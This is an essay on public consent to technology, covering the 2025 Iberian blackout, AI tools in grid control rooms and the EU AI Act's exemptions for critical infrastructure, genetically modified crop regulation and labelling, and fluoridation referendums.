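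In the half hour before the collapse, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings, partly by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting power lines. This left the lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise their voltage. Operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low during the swings. They had to switch them back on by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected.

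Then several large wind and solar plants reduced their output. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, regardless of the voltage, so they absorbed less and the voltage rose. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected to prevent damage, cutting off 355 megawatts (MW) of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW in several provinces almost immediately afterwards. Each loss removed more equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again and more plants disconnected. By 12:33:21 the peninsula had lost its alternating-current links to France.

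The grid's automatic defences worked as designed, but engineers had designed them mainly for falling frequency. They therefore cut off customers, which does nothing to lower a voltage that is already too high. In Söder's tandem analogy, a rider who had been leaning out to keep the bike upright jumped off. The bike began to tip, and the emergency plan was to throw passengers off so that the remaining riders would have less weight to move.

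The panel did not blame any one company or technology. Some conventional generators, including gas and nuclear plants, had also absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and the rules set no financial penalty for this. Spain let its main lines run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in most of Europe, even though some plants could disconnect at 435. Some plants disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which the rules allowed them to. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) adds that the Spanish operator had already asked for rules requiring renewable plants to help control voltage, and was waiting for the regulator's approval. The regulator approved new rules in June 2025, a few weeks after the blackout.

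### What people thought had happened

People began explaining the blackout long before any of this was known. Michigan Public's *After Spain's blackout, critics blamed renewable energy* (2025) reports that many critics of solar and wind power blamed a lack of inertia. The American campaigner Michael Shellenberger did so on the day of the blackout. The theory was reasonable to someone who pictured the grid as a bathtub or a coasting bicycle, since in both pictures a grid with little inertia is fragile. Spain was running largely on solar power, and solar panels add no inertia.

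But the theory was wrong. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, found that the system had more inertia that day than ENTSO-E recommends. Red Eléctrica had an interest in clearing itself, but the European panel's simulations also count against the theory, because Spain and Portugal would still have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia.

Other theories had less evidence. The day after the blackout, Independent on Saturday's *Spain grid operator rules out cyberattack for blackout* (2025) reported that Red Eléctrica said it had found no intrusion into its control systems, and that REN, the Portuguese operator, denied having blamed an "induced atmospheric vibration". Maldita.es (2025), a Spanish fact-checking organization, traced that phrase to several established news outlets that had relied on a Reuters report. Euronews (2025) found people claiming,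 without evidence, that nuclear companies had caused the blackout to save their power stations from closure.

*El 88,2% valora positivamente el comportamiento cívico durante el apagón* (2025), from Spain's state pollster CIS, reports that 46.2% of people surveyed in Spain on 29 and 30 April thought an accident or fault had caused the blackout, and 26.6% thought someone had caused it deliberately. About 60% said the government had given too little information on the day of the blackout. Climate Action Against Disinformation's *Iberian Blackout Polling* (2025) surveyed 1,200 people in Spain in July and let them choose any number of causes from a list.

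| Cause | Chosen by, in Spain | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Too little capacity to control voltage | 43% | This was the central problem |
| Over-reliance on renewable energy | 36% | Not the cause, though the way renewable plants were set up contributed |
| A cyberattack | 10–20% | No sign of an intrusion at Red Eléctrica |
| An experiment on the grid that went wrong | 10–20% | Nothing to support it |
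| The government testing population control | 14% | Nothing to support it |
| A rare atmospheric phenomenon | 7% | The weather agency recorded nothing unusual |

Climate Action Against Disinformation, a coalition that campaigns for climate action, says that 70% of Spaniards "fell for" at least one false account. That seems too harsh, because the figure could be that high only if most of them chose "over-reliance on renewable energy", which is only partly wrong. The panel found that the fixed settings of wind and solar plants made the voltage rise faster. It also traced one of the two earlier swings to the electronics that connect such plants to the grid. Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said the problem was "not renewable energy, but voltage control", according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* (2026). But Álvaro de la Puente Gil, an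 electrical engineer quoted there, warns against using the report to deny that the new technologies create technical problems.

The 43% who chose voltage may not have understood much more than the others. Red Eléctrica and the Spanish government had published their findings the month before, so many people could have recognized the word from the news.

The mistake about inertia could still have practical consequences. A voter who believed it might want Spain to keep its nuclear plants open for their inertia, though more inertia would not have prevented this blackout. She could be partly right by luck, because large conventional plants can also control voltage when they operate as required, and Red Eléctrica ran more gas plants after the blackout for that reason. But renewable plants can control voltage too if the rules require it, and the bathtub analogy does not suggest that solution.

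The investigation shows that trained people can explain the grid after it fails, even if the public can't. The work took more than ten months, and the investigators lacked some evidence because the owners of some plants said they kept no record of when their equipment disconnected. The panel was also not entirely independent. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports that experts from the Austrian and Hungarian operators led it, but its members included employees of the Spanish and Portuguese operators. Still, other engineers can check the panel's work, and several have publicly assessed it.

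### Whether using electricity is consent

The best argument that using the grid creates obligations starts from the benefits customers get. H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people work together under rules that restrict them all, those who benefit owe the others the same restraint. John Rawls later called this the duty of fair play. The grid seems a good example because it works only if people put up with pylons, pay their share and accept being cut off in an emergency, and it would be unfair for someone to take the electricity and refuse all of these.

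Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that people can't create obligations for others simply by doing them good. In his example, your neighbours set up a public-address system and take turns entertaining the street, each for one day. You have sometimes enjoyed listening at your window, but Nozick thought it obvious that you would not have to give up a day when your turn came. A. John Simmons replied in defence of the principle of fair play that people might owe something for benefits they have accepted rather than merely received. An electricity customer accepts her benefits much more clearly than Nozick's listener, because she had to apply for a connection.

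Even if this argument works, it does not show that she has consented, because fair play is supposed to create obligations without consent. That is why it appeals to philosophers who doubt that citizens have consented to their governments. The obligation is also limited, since it may require her to pay for the wires and accept her turn without power during a shortage, but it gives nobody permission to change how the grid works or put a new line across her field.

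A customer's contract with her electricity supplier is real consent, but it covers little. She has agreed to pay a price and to be disconnected if she doesn't, but not to Spain running its lines at 435 kilovolts. Her supplier could not have offered her a different voltage if she had objected. Inferring broader consent from her use of electricity relies on the idea of tacit consent. David Hume objected that staying on a ship shows consent to the captain's authority only if the passenger could get off, and the same objection applies to using the grid.

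The blackout gave some idea of what leaving the grid would involve. When the state pollster asked people what they had missed most, 62.1% mentioned electricity at home, for example to cook or keep medicines cold, 55.5% mentioned telephones and 26.3% the internet. Solar panels and a large battery could have kept someone's fridge running, but not the phone network.

Many Amish communities in the United States forbid connection to the public grid because they don't want to depend on the outside world, although they often allow batteries and generators. Their members can live without the grid because their neighbours, workshops and churches are organized around doing so. This shows that a community can refuse the grid after generations of preparation, but not that a tenant in Madrid can, so her monthly payment is evidence only of acceptance.

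### When people could say no

In 2008 the lower house of the Dutch parliament passed a bill to put a smart meter in every home. The meters would record electricity use every 15 minutes and gas use every hour, and send the readings to the grid operator. Anyone who refused one could face a fine of up to €17,000 or six months in prison. Privacy lawyers at Tilburg University, working for the Dutch consumers' association, concluded that compulsory meters would breach the right to private life, because such detailed readings show when people are at home, asleep or on holiday. The Senate refused to pass the bill in April 2009. Two years later parliament adopted a version that let households refuse the meter or have one that the operator would not read remotely.

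Few members of the public could have explained how a smart meter works, but they didn't need to. They objected to who would know what about them, and to the punishment for refusing. This fits Onora O'Neill's view that people who consent must understand which of their expectations they are giving up, but don't need to understand the mechanism. Letting people refuse was also easier than with most infrastructure, since one household can keep its old meter without cutting off its neighbors' power. Maine's regulator allowed refusal on less generous terms in 2011, when people objected to wireless meters on grounds of health and privacy. Customers of Central Maine Power could keep their old meters if they paid $12 a month, so poorer customers had a weaker right to refuse.

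Individuals cannot refuse a transmission line. Central Maine Power and its parent company wanted to build one through western Maine to carry hydroelectric power from Quebec to Massachusetts. Part of the route ran through forest with no existing line. Opponents objected to the damage to the forest, doubted that the project would do much for the climate, and asked why Maine should bear the burden when most of the power would go to another state. They also disliked Central Maine Power, which had a poor reputation for billing and customer service. In November 2021, about 59% of voters approved a law to stop the line.

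By then the company had permits and had started building. Maine's highest court ruled in 2022 that the law could not stop the project if the company had already built enough of it in good faith, and a jury decided in 2023 that it had. Construction resumed, and the line went into service in January 2026. Voters had rejected the line by a large majority, but regulators had already authorized it, and in practice the public could no longer revoke that approval once construction was far enough along.

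In 2023 Mainers voted on whether to replace the state's two big electricity companies, Central Maine Power and Versant, with a publicly owned utility under a mostly elected board. Supporters complained about high bills, frequent power cuts and profits that went to foreign owners. Opponents warned that buying out the companies would bring billions of dollars in debt, years of lawsuits and political interference. About 70% voted no. The companies' owners spent tens of millions of dollars on the campaign, far more than supporters did.

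This is about as close as any public has come to choosing who runs its wires, and the companies could reasonably say that voters had kept them. But some people who voted no in 2023 presumably disliked the companies and feared the debt more. In 2021, the same electorate had rejected the biggest project that one of the companies, Central Maine Power, had ever proposed. Each vote authorized, or tried to forbid, a particular thing, so neither shows that Mainers consented to whatever the company did.

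People argued about privacy, money, forests and trust, and hardly any of these disputes depended on technical facts that only an engineer could follow. They could have argued just as well if they had believed that electricity was literally water. The blackout was different, because voters who wanted to prevent another one had to know what had gone wrong.

### AI in the control room

Most grid operators that use AI use it to inform human decisions. NESO, the British grid operator, uses machine learning on satellite images to forecast solar power over the next few hours, and its engineers use the forecasts when deciding how much spare capacity to keep ready. NESO's *‘Sonar of the power grid’* describes software that measures frequency and power flows 50 times a second and uses machine learning to help engineers see how much inertia each region has. TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission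 grid, has developed a tool that suggests ways to reroute power around an overloaded line, and the operator chooses one. In 2025 California's grid operator began a trial of generative AI that searches reports of equipment out of service, which engineers had done by hand. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, is working with Google on AI to process applications to connect new power plants.

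People still review the decisions in all of these cases, so none is an AI-run system. The Chinese hydropower company's platform in Sichuan, which also handles dispatch, may be closer to one if its staff rarely change its proposals.

Operators have mostly approved these tools themselves. Regulators approve the reliability rules that an operator must follow, and often its budget, but they don't usually license each piece of software. For example, an innovation scheme overseen by the energy regulator Ofgem funded the project that led to the British solar forecasts. No electorate seems to have voted on any of these tools, which is unsurprising, since few people would turn out for such a vote.

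The human review may not last. On 28 April 2025, about 20 seconds passed between the first and last of the three big disconnections. Nobody in a control room could have considered an AI's suggestion and approved it in that time. The panel recommended that operators switch shunt reactors automatically, because doing it by hand had been too slow. Simple automatic controls could do that without AI. But if AI turns out to handle fast and complicated emergencies better than simple controls, the same reasoning will apply to it, and the decisions with the worst possible consequences might be the first that people stop reviewing.

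### Whether old acceptance covers a new operator

A utility that wanted to hand control to an AI could argue that customers have never chosen who runs the grid. In October 2024 the British grid operator passed from private to state ownership, and most customers probably did not notice. They had also lived for decades with switches that cut power to whole districts without anyone's approval. If they accepted all that, the utility could argue, they have already accepted an operator they can't see, making decisions they don't understand, too quickly for anyone to check.

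The example of the British operator works against the utility. The Energy Act 2023, which Parliament debated and passed, gave new authorization for the change of ownership, so the change did not depend on what customers had accepted before. Customers' acceptance can't authorize anything, old or new, so the utility would have to show that its existing licence lets an AI take over.

Existing licences might well allow an operator to use AI, since they tend to set out what the operator must achieve and include little about the software, but legitimacy is harder to establish. The grid's automatic switches follow rules that engineers wrote in advance, such as disconnecting a certain district when the grid's frequency falls to a certain level. A council can read the rule, object that the district includes a hospital, and get it changed. After the Iberian blackout, investigators compared the settings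 of individual plants with the rules and found many that were wrong. An AI that has learned from data when to disconnect a district may have no rule that anyone can read beforehand, and investigators might not be able to explain afterwards why it chose that district.

This difference should not be exaggerated, because some decisions on the old grid were already being made with nobody watching. Rooftop solar systems in Spain also disconnected in large numbers, and the grid operators could neither see nor control them. People accepted this partly because they did not know about it. Nobody demanded a referendum on a million inverters, so it would be odd to demand one on a forecasting tool.

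Whether an old licence covers a new tool therefore depends largely on which expectations the tool would change. A better solar forecast leaves the same people in charge, so an old licence can plausibly cover it. But customers probably assume, without thinking about it, that a person decides which homes lose power in a shortage and can be made to defend the decision. If an AI made that decision, customers who had accepted "the grid operator" would have the same complaint as the Louisiana communities that had accepted a "chemical facility". The utility could avoid this complaint by asking for a new authorization before the change.

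### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing or operating the electricity supply. The same rule covers water, gas, heating, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. Makers of these systems have to manage risks, keep records and design for human oversight. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone most of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

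But the Act exempts critical infrastructure from three of the rules that do most to inform the public:

- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. It excludes critical infrastructure.
- Article 27 makes public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. It excludes critical infrastructure too.
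- Article 49 makes companies list high-risk systems in an EU database, most of which is public. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead, and the Act does not require these to be public.

The Act's recitals, where lawmakers give their reasons, do not explain these exemptions. They merely repeat that critical infrastructure should be registered only nationally. The most likely reason is security, since a public list of the software that protects power grids would help an attacker. This may justify keeping the register secret, but it doesn't justify dropping the other two duties. Police forces also have secrets, and the Act created a non-public section of the database for them. But it still requires them to assess the impact on rights, and it does not exclude police systems as a class from the right to an explanation.

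Lawmakers may also have thought that a grid operator makes decisions about lines and districts rather than particular people. That is true of most of its decisions, and other EU laws already require operators to plan for emergencies and decide which users should keep their power longest. A general explanation to the whole district would make more sense than thousands of individual ones, but the Act does not require that either.

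Some AI in the control room may fall outside the high-risk class. The recitals describe a safety component of infrastructure as something that protects it but is "not necessary in order for the system to function", such as a system that monitors water pressure. An AI that dispatches power would be necessary for the grid to function, so a utility could argue that it isn't a safety component. It would be strange to regulate AI that protects the grid more strictly than AI that runs it, as this reading would. A regulator would have a good reply, because the definition in the Act is wider and includes components whose failure endangers people.

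Once the rules apply, Article 86 will let a person who is refused a loan because of an AI's assessment ask the bank for an explanation, but it will give no such right to a person who depends on a ventilator at home in a district that an AI selects for disconnection.

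## Genetically modified crops: consent refused

Shoppers can refuse genetically modified food much more easily than households can leave the electricity grid. Many Europeans have refused it since the late 1990s, when supermarkets began removing modified ingredients from their own-brand products. Farmers in the European Union grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, and they grow it mostly in Spain. Supporters often say that the public refused the technology out of ignorance. Ignorance may invalidate consent, but it is less clear that it invalidates a refusal.

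### Inserting a gene and editing one

To make maize that kills caterpillars, engineers copy a gene for an insecticidal protein from a soil bacterium. They add a stretch of DNA that switches the gene on, then put both into maize cells, either by firing them in on tiny metal particles or by using another bacterium that naturally inserts DNA into plants. The gene lands at a more or less random place in the maize's DNA. The engineers grow plants from the cells that took it up and discard those in which the gene works badly or has disrupted something else. Biologists call this transgenesis when the gene comes from a species that could not interbreed with the crop.

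Gene editing usually changes DNA the plant already has. In CRISPR, the best-known method, a guide molecule leads an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, which the enzyme cuts. The cell repairs the cut, often losing or adding a few DNA letters, which can switch a gene off. If engineers also supply a piece of DNA, the cell may insert it at the cut. That piece can come from an unrelated species, so an edited plant can be transgenic too.

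Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2024), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, repeat comparisons of CRISPR to "molecular scissors" and a "surgical scalpel", and of transgenesis to a "blacksmith's hammer". Journalists often describe CRISPR as "cut and paste". The phrase conveys that the engineer chooses the place, but she often only cuts the DNA and leaves the cell to repair it, which she cannot fully control. The enzyme may also cut a similar stretch of DNA elsewhere, so she has to check for unwanted changes. The phrase fits transgenesis even less well, because the inserted gene lands at random.

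English law uses the term "precision breeding" for making a plant or animal whose engineered features could also have come from traditional breeding. The legal definition does not depend on how precise the method was. The word "breeding" fairly describes how the features could have arisen, but it hides how people produced them. Defra, the British farm ministry, itself refers to "modern precision breeding methods for generating genetically modified plants" in its *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026). It was explaining EU law, which classes these plants as genetically modified, but the official lists of seed varieties in England must also mark them that way, as the judge Johnson (2026) points out in *Beyond GM & Ors v Secretary of State*. Accepting a "precision-bred" tomato is therefore not clearly consent to a genetically modified one.

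Paul Lewis, an English professor, coined "Frankenfood" in a letter to the *New York Times* in 1992. The word suggests a monster sewn together from parts, which poorly describes a maize plant with one or two new genes among tens of thousands. But in Mary Shelley's novel, Frankenstein also abandons his creature and refuses to take responsibility for what it does. Many objectors raise a similar concern about who will take responsibility for the effects of modified crops.

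### What the strongest opponents know

Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, asked 501 Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, how opposed to modified food they were and how concerned about it. They then asked the participants how well they understood modified food and gave them 15 true-or-false statements about science, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms". Five were about genetics. Each answer scored between −3 and 3 points, depending on whether it was right and how sure the person was.

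On average, the strongest opponents scored lowest on the quiz and rated their own understanding highest, but the differences were modest. From the weakest opposition to the strongest, the average score fell by about 8 points on a range from −45 to 45, and self-rated understanding rose by about 1.6 points out of 7. The reported statistics imply that opposition accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores and 9% in self-ratings, so many strong opponents did well on the quiz.

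A second study used a ten-question genetics quiz in three countries:

| Country | People | Self-rated knowledge (1 to 5), per extra point of opposition | Correct answers, per extra point of opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 540 | up 0.11 | down 2 percentage points |
| Germany | 519 | up 0.11 | down 0.4 (not significant) |
| France | 500 | up 0.16 | down 0.6 (not significant) |

So in Germany and France the study found clear evidence that stronger opponents were more confident in their knowledge, but no clear evidence that they knew less. Fernbach and colleagues think it missed a real effect there, because a much larger European survey from 2005 showed knowledge falling as opposition rose in 20 of 25 countries, including those two. They are probably right, though the correlations were again small (−0.16 in France and −0.18 in Germany).

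Robinson (2019) collects objections to the research in *Are GM food opponents stupid?*, written for GMWatch, a group that campaigns against modified crops. One is that "extreme" is a loaded word for people at the top of a seven-point scale. The researchers invited this objection, since CU Boulder's press release, *Genetically modified food opponents know less than they think, research finds*, quotes Fernbach on "the psychology of extremism". Another objection is that online samples are unreliable. The first sample matched the American population on age, gender, income, education and ethnicity, but people who join survey panels may still differ from those who don't.

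The more serious objection is that the quiz measured the wrong knowledge. Fernbach and colleagues partly anticipated this in a further study, where 73% of those with concerns gave food safety or health as their main reason, and the pattern held among them. But to judge whether a food is safe, a person needs to know who tested it, for how long and what they looked for, and the quiz covered none of this. Participants also rated their knowledge of modified food, while the quiz tested their knowledge of science in general. A woman who knows which companies sell modified seed and which weedkiller is used with it could reasonably rate herself highly and still get a question about electrons wrong.

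Later research supports the finding only in part. In 2022 a team that included Light and Fernbach reported the same pattern across seven scientific controversies and for Covid vaccines. In 2023 Simone Lackner and colleagues used four large surveys from Europe and the United States to measure overconfidence by how often people gave a wrong answer instead of "don't know". Overconfidence peaked among people with middling knowledge, who also had the least positive attitudes to science. Overconfidence and hostility therefore seem to go together, but it is less certain that the most hostile people know the least.

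### What objectors ask about

Critics use the name "deficit model" for the idea that people distrust a technology because they lack knowledge, and will accept it once informed. Some evidence supports it. A 2008 analysis of nearly 200 surveys found that people who knew more science viewed it slightly more favourably. In 2019, Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues found that students who learned the science of genetically modified food over five weeks became more positive about it. But the correlation in the surveys was below 0.1, which leaves most of the variation in people's attitudes unexplained.

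The sociologist Brian Wynne became the model's best-known critic through his work with sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. In 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto their hills, and the government restricted the sale of their sheep. Officials first said the restrictions would last about three weeks, but the last ones ended in 2012. The officials had relied on research on clay soils, which trap caesium, while the hills have acid, peaty soils that leave it available to plants. The farmers could not have explained the chemistry, but they knew their land, and they had seen officials confidently make a wrong prediction.

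Wynne and his colleagues then studied modified crops in a project called PABE, which held 55 focus groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 1998 and 2000. Some participants had false beliefs about genetics, but these did not seem to drive their opinions. Participants asked why anyone needed the crops, who would profit, who had decided to develop them, whether regulators could control large companies, and who would be responsible if something went wrong. Many mentioned "mad cow disease", because British ministers had insisted that beef was safe before admitting in 1996 that the disease had probably infected people. Participants assumed that unexpected effects would occur and did not demand zero risk, but they distrusted officials who denied that there would be any such effects.

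Focus groups show what people talk about, which may not be what caused their opinions. A person who finds modified food disgusting may prefer to talk about corporate power. The American study, in which 73% gave safety as their main reason, does not necessarily contradict PABE, because respondents had to choose from a short list that did not include distrust of the people who say the food is safe.

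In 2003 the British government paid for a public debate called GM Nation, with more than 600 meetings and about 37,000 completed questionnaires. Just over half of the respondents said they never wanted modified crops grown in Britain. But they had chosen to take part, and a representative survey that year found weaker opposition, with a little over a third against modified food and about one in eight in favour. The organizers had expected self-selection to skew the results, so they also recruited 77 people with no history of involvement in the issue, who met twice, two weeks apart, and looked into the subject in between.

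Those 77 became more worried about the risks, but also more willing to believe in some benefits, especially for medicine and poor countries. Robinson quotes Michael Antoniou, a geneticist who sat on the debate's science panel, as saying that concern grew with knowledge, but leaves out the change in views on benefits. McPhetres's students had learned biology, while the 77 also read about companies, regulators and past mistakes. Whether information makes people more favourable may depend on which information they get, and whoever chooses it can influence the result.

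### Refusing by ballot

In November 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops commercially. Parliament has extended it each time it was due to expire, most recently to 2030. A national research programme looked for harm to health or the environment during the ban's first years and reported in 2012 that it had found none, but parliament continued to extend the ban. Many Swiss farmers valued selling food as free of genetic modification, and fields in Switzerland are small and close together, so keeping crops apart is expensive. Neither reason depends on the crops being dangerous. The ban allows research and imports of approved, labelled food.

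American voters decided whether modified food should be labelled, rather than whether the crops should be grown. Measures to require labels lost narrowly in California in 2012 and Washington in 2013, and heavily in Colorado in 2014. Oregon's measure lost the same year by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million. Polls had usually found around nine in ten Americans in favour of labels. Food and seed companies spent about $46 million against the Californian measure, around five times what its supporters spent, and warned that it would raise food prices.

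Narrow majorities in three states, and a large one in Colorado, rejected a particular rule, but those results do not show that Americans consented to eating modified food. The rule would have let the minority refuse modified food for themselves, so the majority in effect also decided how easily everyone else could refuse it.

### What a label allows, and where pollen stops it

A label lets a shopper refuse genetically modified food without stopping her neighbours from buying it, which is close to a patient's right to refuse treatment. By contrast, if ten people had a veto over a chemical plant, they could stop the whole town from having it. The shopper has to recognize the word on the packet, but she doesn't need to know any genetics. Labelling does cost other shoppers some money, because companies have to keep modified and unmodified ingredients apart all the way from the farm.

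Opposition to genetically modified food fell by 19% in Vermont, relative to other states, after it became the first state to enforce a labeling law in July 2016. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found this by comparing surveys from Vermont and the rest of the country, with 7,871 responses in all, from before and after the labels appeared. The result runs against opponents' claim that labels frighten people for no reason. In 2012 the board of the American Association for the Advancement of Science had said that labels could only "mislead and falsely alarm consumers".

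The most likely explanation is that people fear a risk less when they can avoid it. The evidence comes from one small state, so something else there could have caused the change, and Congress replaced Vermont's law within a month (though many companies kept the labels for a while). Still, the labels do not seem to have alarmed people. The national rules that followed used the word "bioengineered" and let companies provide the information through a code that shoppers scan with a phone. Campaigners sued, and the Center for Food Safety's *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026) calls the court's final decision on remedies, in August 2026, a major victory for consumers.

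A farmer cannot refuse so easily, because wind and insects carry pollen from a modified crop to a related one next door, and the seed from that field may then contain the new gene. Johnson lists precautions an organic farmer can take, including leaving buffer strips, growing different crops from the neighbour's, and planting at a different time so that the two fields do not flower together. The farmer who refuses modified crops has to take these precautions, which reduce mixing but do not end it. EU law tolerates some mixing, and requires no label on food if the modified material is accidentally present and makes up less than 0.9% of an ingredient.

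In 2010, wind blew seed-bearing cut stalks of genetically modified canola onto Steve Marsh's organic farm in Western Australia. He lost organic certification for about 70% of the farm and sued his neighbour, who had grown the crop legally. Marsh lost the case in 2014 and again on appeal.

### The new European rules

In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants fall under the same law as transgenic ones, so they needed a risk assessment, an authorization and a label. EU institutions agreed on a replacement in December 2025 and adopted it on 17 June 2026. The *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) covers plants made with these techniques, unless they contain genes from species they could not interbreed with, and divides them into two categories.

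Category 1 is for plants that could have arisen in nature or by conventional breeding, with limits on the size and number of the changes. Once officials confirm that a plant qualifies, EU law treats it like any other plant. Plants designed to tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide cannot qualify. Everything else falls into category 2, where the old rules on authorization and labels remain and member states can still ban cultivation. According to the European Commission, the new rules apply from 17 July 2028, and until then the old ones cover all gene-edited plants.

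Seed bags for category 1 plants will carry a label, and a public database will list the plants, but food made from them will not be labelled. The European Parliament had wanted food labelled too, but its environment committee dropped this demand in January 2026, according to *EU council adopts new NGT regulation for gene edited crops* (2026). Farmers will therefore be able to refuse the seed, but shoppers will not be able to tell from the packet whether bread contains these plants.

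The lawmakers' main reason is that these plants are equivalent to conventional ones and carry comparable risks. They also point out that a laboratory cannot distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one with identical DNA. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the EU requires egg labels that show how farmers kept the hens, even though no laboratory can reliably tell from an egg whether the hen could go outdoors. Inspectors check the farms and their records instead. The equivalence argument addresses worries about what is in the plant, but not objections to patents on seeds, which the new rules still largely allow, according to EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026).

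Europeans who want to avoid category 1 food will be able to buy organic, since organic farmers may not use category 1 plants, though unavoidable traces will not break the rules. Organic food usually costs more, so they will usually have to pay to avoid category 1 food, as customers in Maine paid to keep their old electricity meters. The change also affects people outside the EU. GMWatch's *Review 606* reports a Swiss campaign against unlabelled food from EU crops. Switzerland bans growing modified crops, but that ban would not stop imports of the food.

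Since November 2025, companies have been able to sell approved gene-edited food in England without labelling it. Beyond GM, a campaign group, challenged the rules in court with two organic farmers and Joanna Blythman, a food journalist who avoids modified food. Blythman argued that the rules undermined her right to choose not to eat it, and the government replied that she had no such right. In June 2026, Johnson found that avoiding the food had become harder for shoppers. Public registers list approved products, but shoppers can't reliably use them to find out whether a particular loaf contains one or whether a cow ate modified feed.

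The claim succeeded because officials had wrongly told the minister that the law gave him no power to require labels on food. He had approved the rules without knowing about one of his main options, so even the person who authorized them on the public's behalf had not made an informed choice. GMWatch's *Court papers reveal Defra’s secret bid* reports that a new minister, 11 days into the job, decided to keep the policy after a meeting of about 15 minutes, 19 days after the judgment. The claimants have brought a second claim. *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* (Case, 2026) reported that the court would consider in November what to do about the rules. A trade deal with the EU that month keeps the English system in place until 2028, and *Has agri-food innovation taken a bullet?* (Morrison, 2026) describes its future after that as uncertain.

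### Whether an uninformed refusal binds

A surgeon must respect a patient's refusal of an operation even if she has a bad reason for it or declined to hear about the risks. O'Neill's account of consent helps to explain why. A person needs to know what she is giving up when she gives up a claim, but she can refuse without that knowledge because she keeps the claims she already had. In 2005 fewer than half of Europeans knew that ordinary tomatoes contain genes. A shopper who avoids modified tomatoes because she thinks ordinary ones have no genes is mistaken, but her mistake doesn't entitle anyone to feed her one secretly.

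This argument supports a shopper's refusal better than it supports a ban. Unlike a patient's refusal, a ban also stops a farmer who wants to plant the seed and a neighbour who wants to eat the crop, even though neither has refused anything. A ban therefore seems to need the same kind of justification as a permit.

Supporters of a ban can reply that planting is not a private act either, because pollen spreads to neighbouring fields. They can add that waiting keeps more options open, since a country that bans a crop can allow it later but may be unable to remove a new gene once it has spread into wild relatives. This is a good reason for caution while people are still learning about a crop, and for an expiry date like the Swiss one, which makes parliament decide again. It is less persuasive when delay also does irreversible harm.

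Golden rice, the standard example, was given genes that make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has long estimated that 250,000 to 500,000 children go blind each year from lack of vitamin A, and that about half of them die within a year. Engineers produced the first plants in 1999, but the Philippines did not permit farmers to grow the rice until 2021, and a court revoked the permit in 2024 after farmers' groups and Greenpeace brought a case. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life since 2002 because of the delay.

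That estimate wrongly assumes the rice was ready by 2002. The first version made too little beta-carotene. A later one yielded badly in the field, and researchers found the inserted genes had landed in a gene the rice needed for normal growth. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that such problems explained the delay better than protests did. They were probably right about the years before 2016, but the 2024 ruling stopped a rice that farmers had already harvested. If that rice would have prevented some blindness, the refusal has victims, most of them too young to have had any part in it.

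Someone who votes for a ban should therefore know whom it will hurt and what else could help them. For golden rice, the alternatives include vitamin capsules and a more varied diet. A voter can learn this without knowing how a gene works, so a quiz about electrons would not show whether she had learned it.

In 2002, when nearly three million Zambians faced hunger, their government refused American maize because some of it was genetically modified. Officials feared for the health of people who ate maize at almost every meal, and for exports to Europe if farmers planted the grain. Neighbouring countries accepted the maize once it was milled and could no longer be planted, but Zambia refused the flour too. The World Food Programme found other food, and the mass starvation that some had predicted apparently did not follow, though the government could not have known this when it refused. It never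 asked hungry people whether they would refuse the maize, but presumed that they would, much as defence ministries presume consent. It could have labelled the flour and let people decide, although those with nothing else to eat would have had little freedom to refuse.

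## Asking the public: referendums and citizens' panels

The Zambian government could have found out what hungry people thought about the maize by asking them. A government can ask everyone about a technology in a referendum, or it can ask a citizens' panel, a group of lay people who hear evidence, deliberate and give a judgment. Either way, people answer explicitly, so nobody has to infer their consent from silence or a paid electricity bill. But a majority cannot consent for the people it outvotes, nor can a panel consent for people outside it.

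### Fluoride in the water

American towns began adding fluoride to drinking water in the 1940s to reduce tooth decay in children. A household cannot easily refuse it, because everyone's water comes through the same pipes. By May 1956 about 1,300 communities had fluoridated their water. A council or another governing body nearly always made the decision, and only about 6% of these communities decided by referendum.

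Voters were less willing than councils to fluoridate water. They are usually estimated to have rejected fluoridation in roughly three-fifths of the referendums of the 1950s and 1960s, although most dentists and doctors supported it. Polls before a campaign often found large majorities in favour, but voters then rejected it heavily.

*The sociology of the fluoridation controversy* (Martin, 1989) reviews dozens of social science studies of these defeats. An early study found that opponents were less likely to have finished high school. Later studies found support among both the most and the least educated, with more opposition in between. Another theory was that people who felt powerless were using the vote to hit back at doctors and officials. But people's schooling and sense of powerlessness change little in a few weeks, so neither explains why opinion swung during campaigns.

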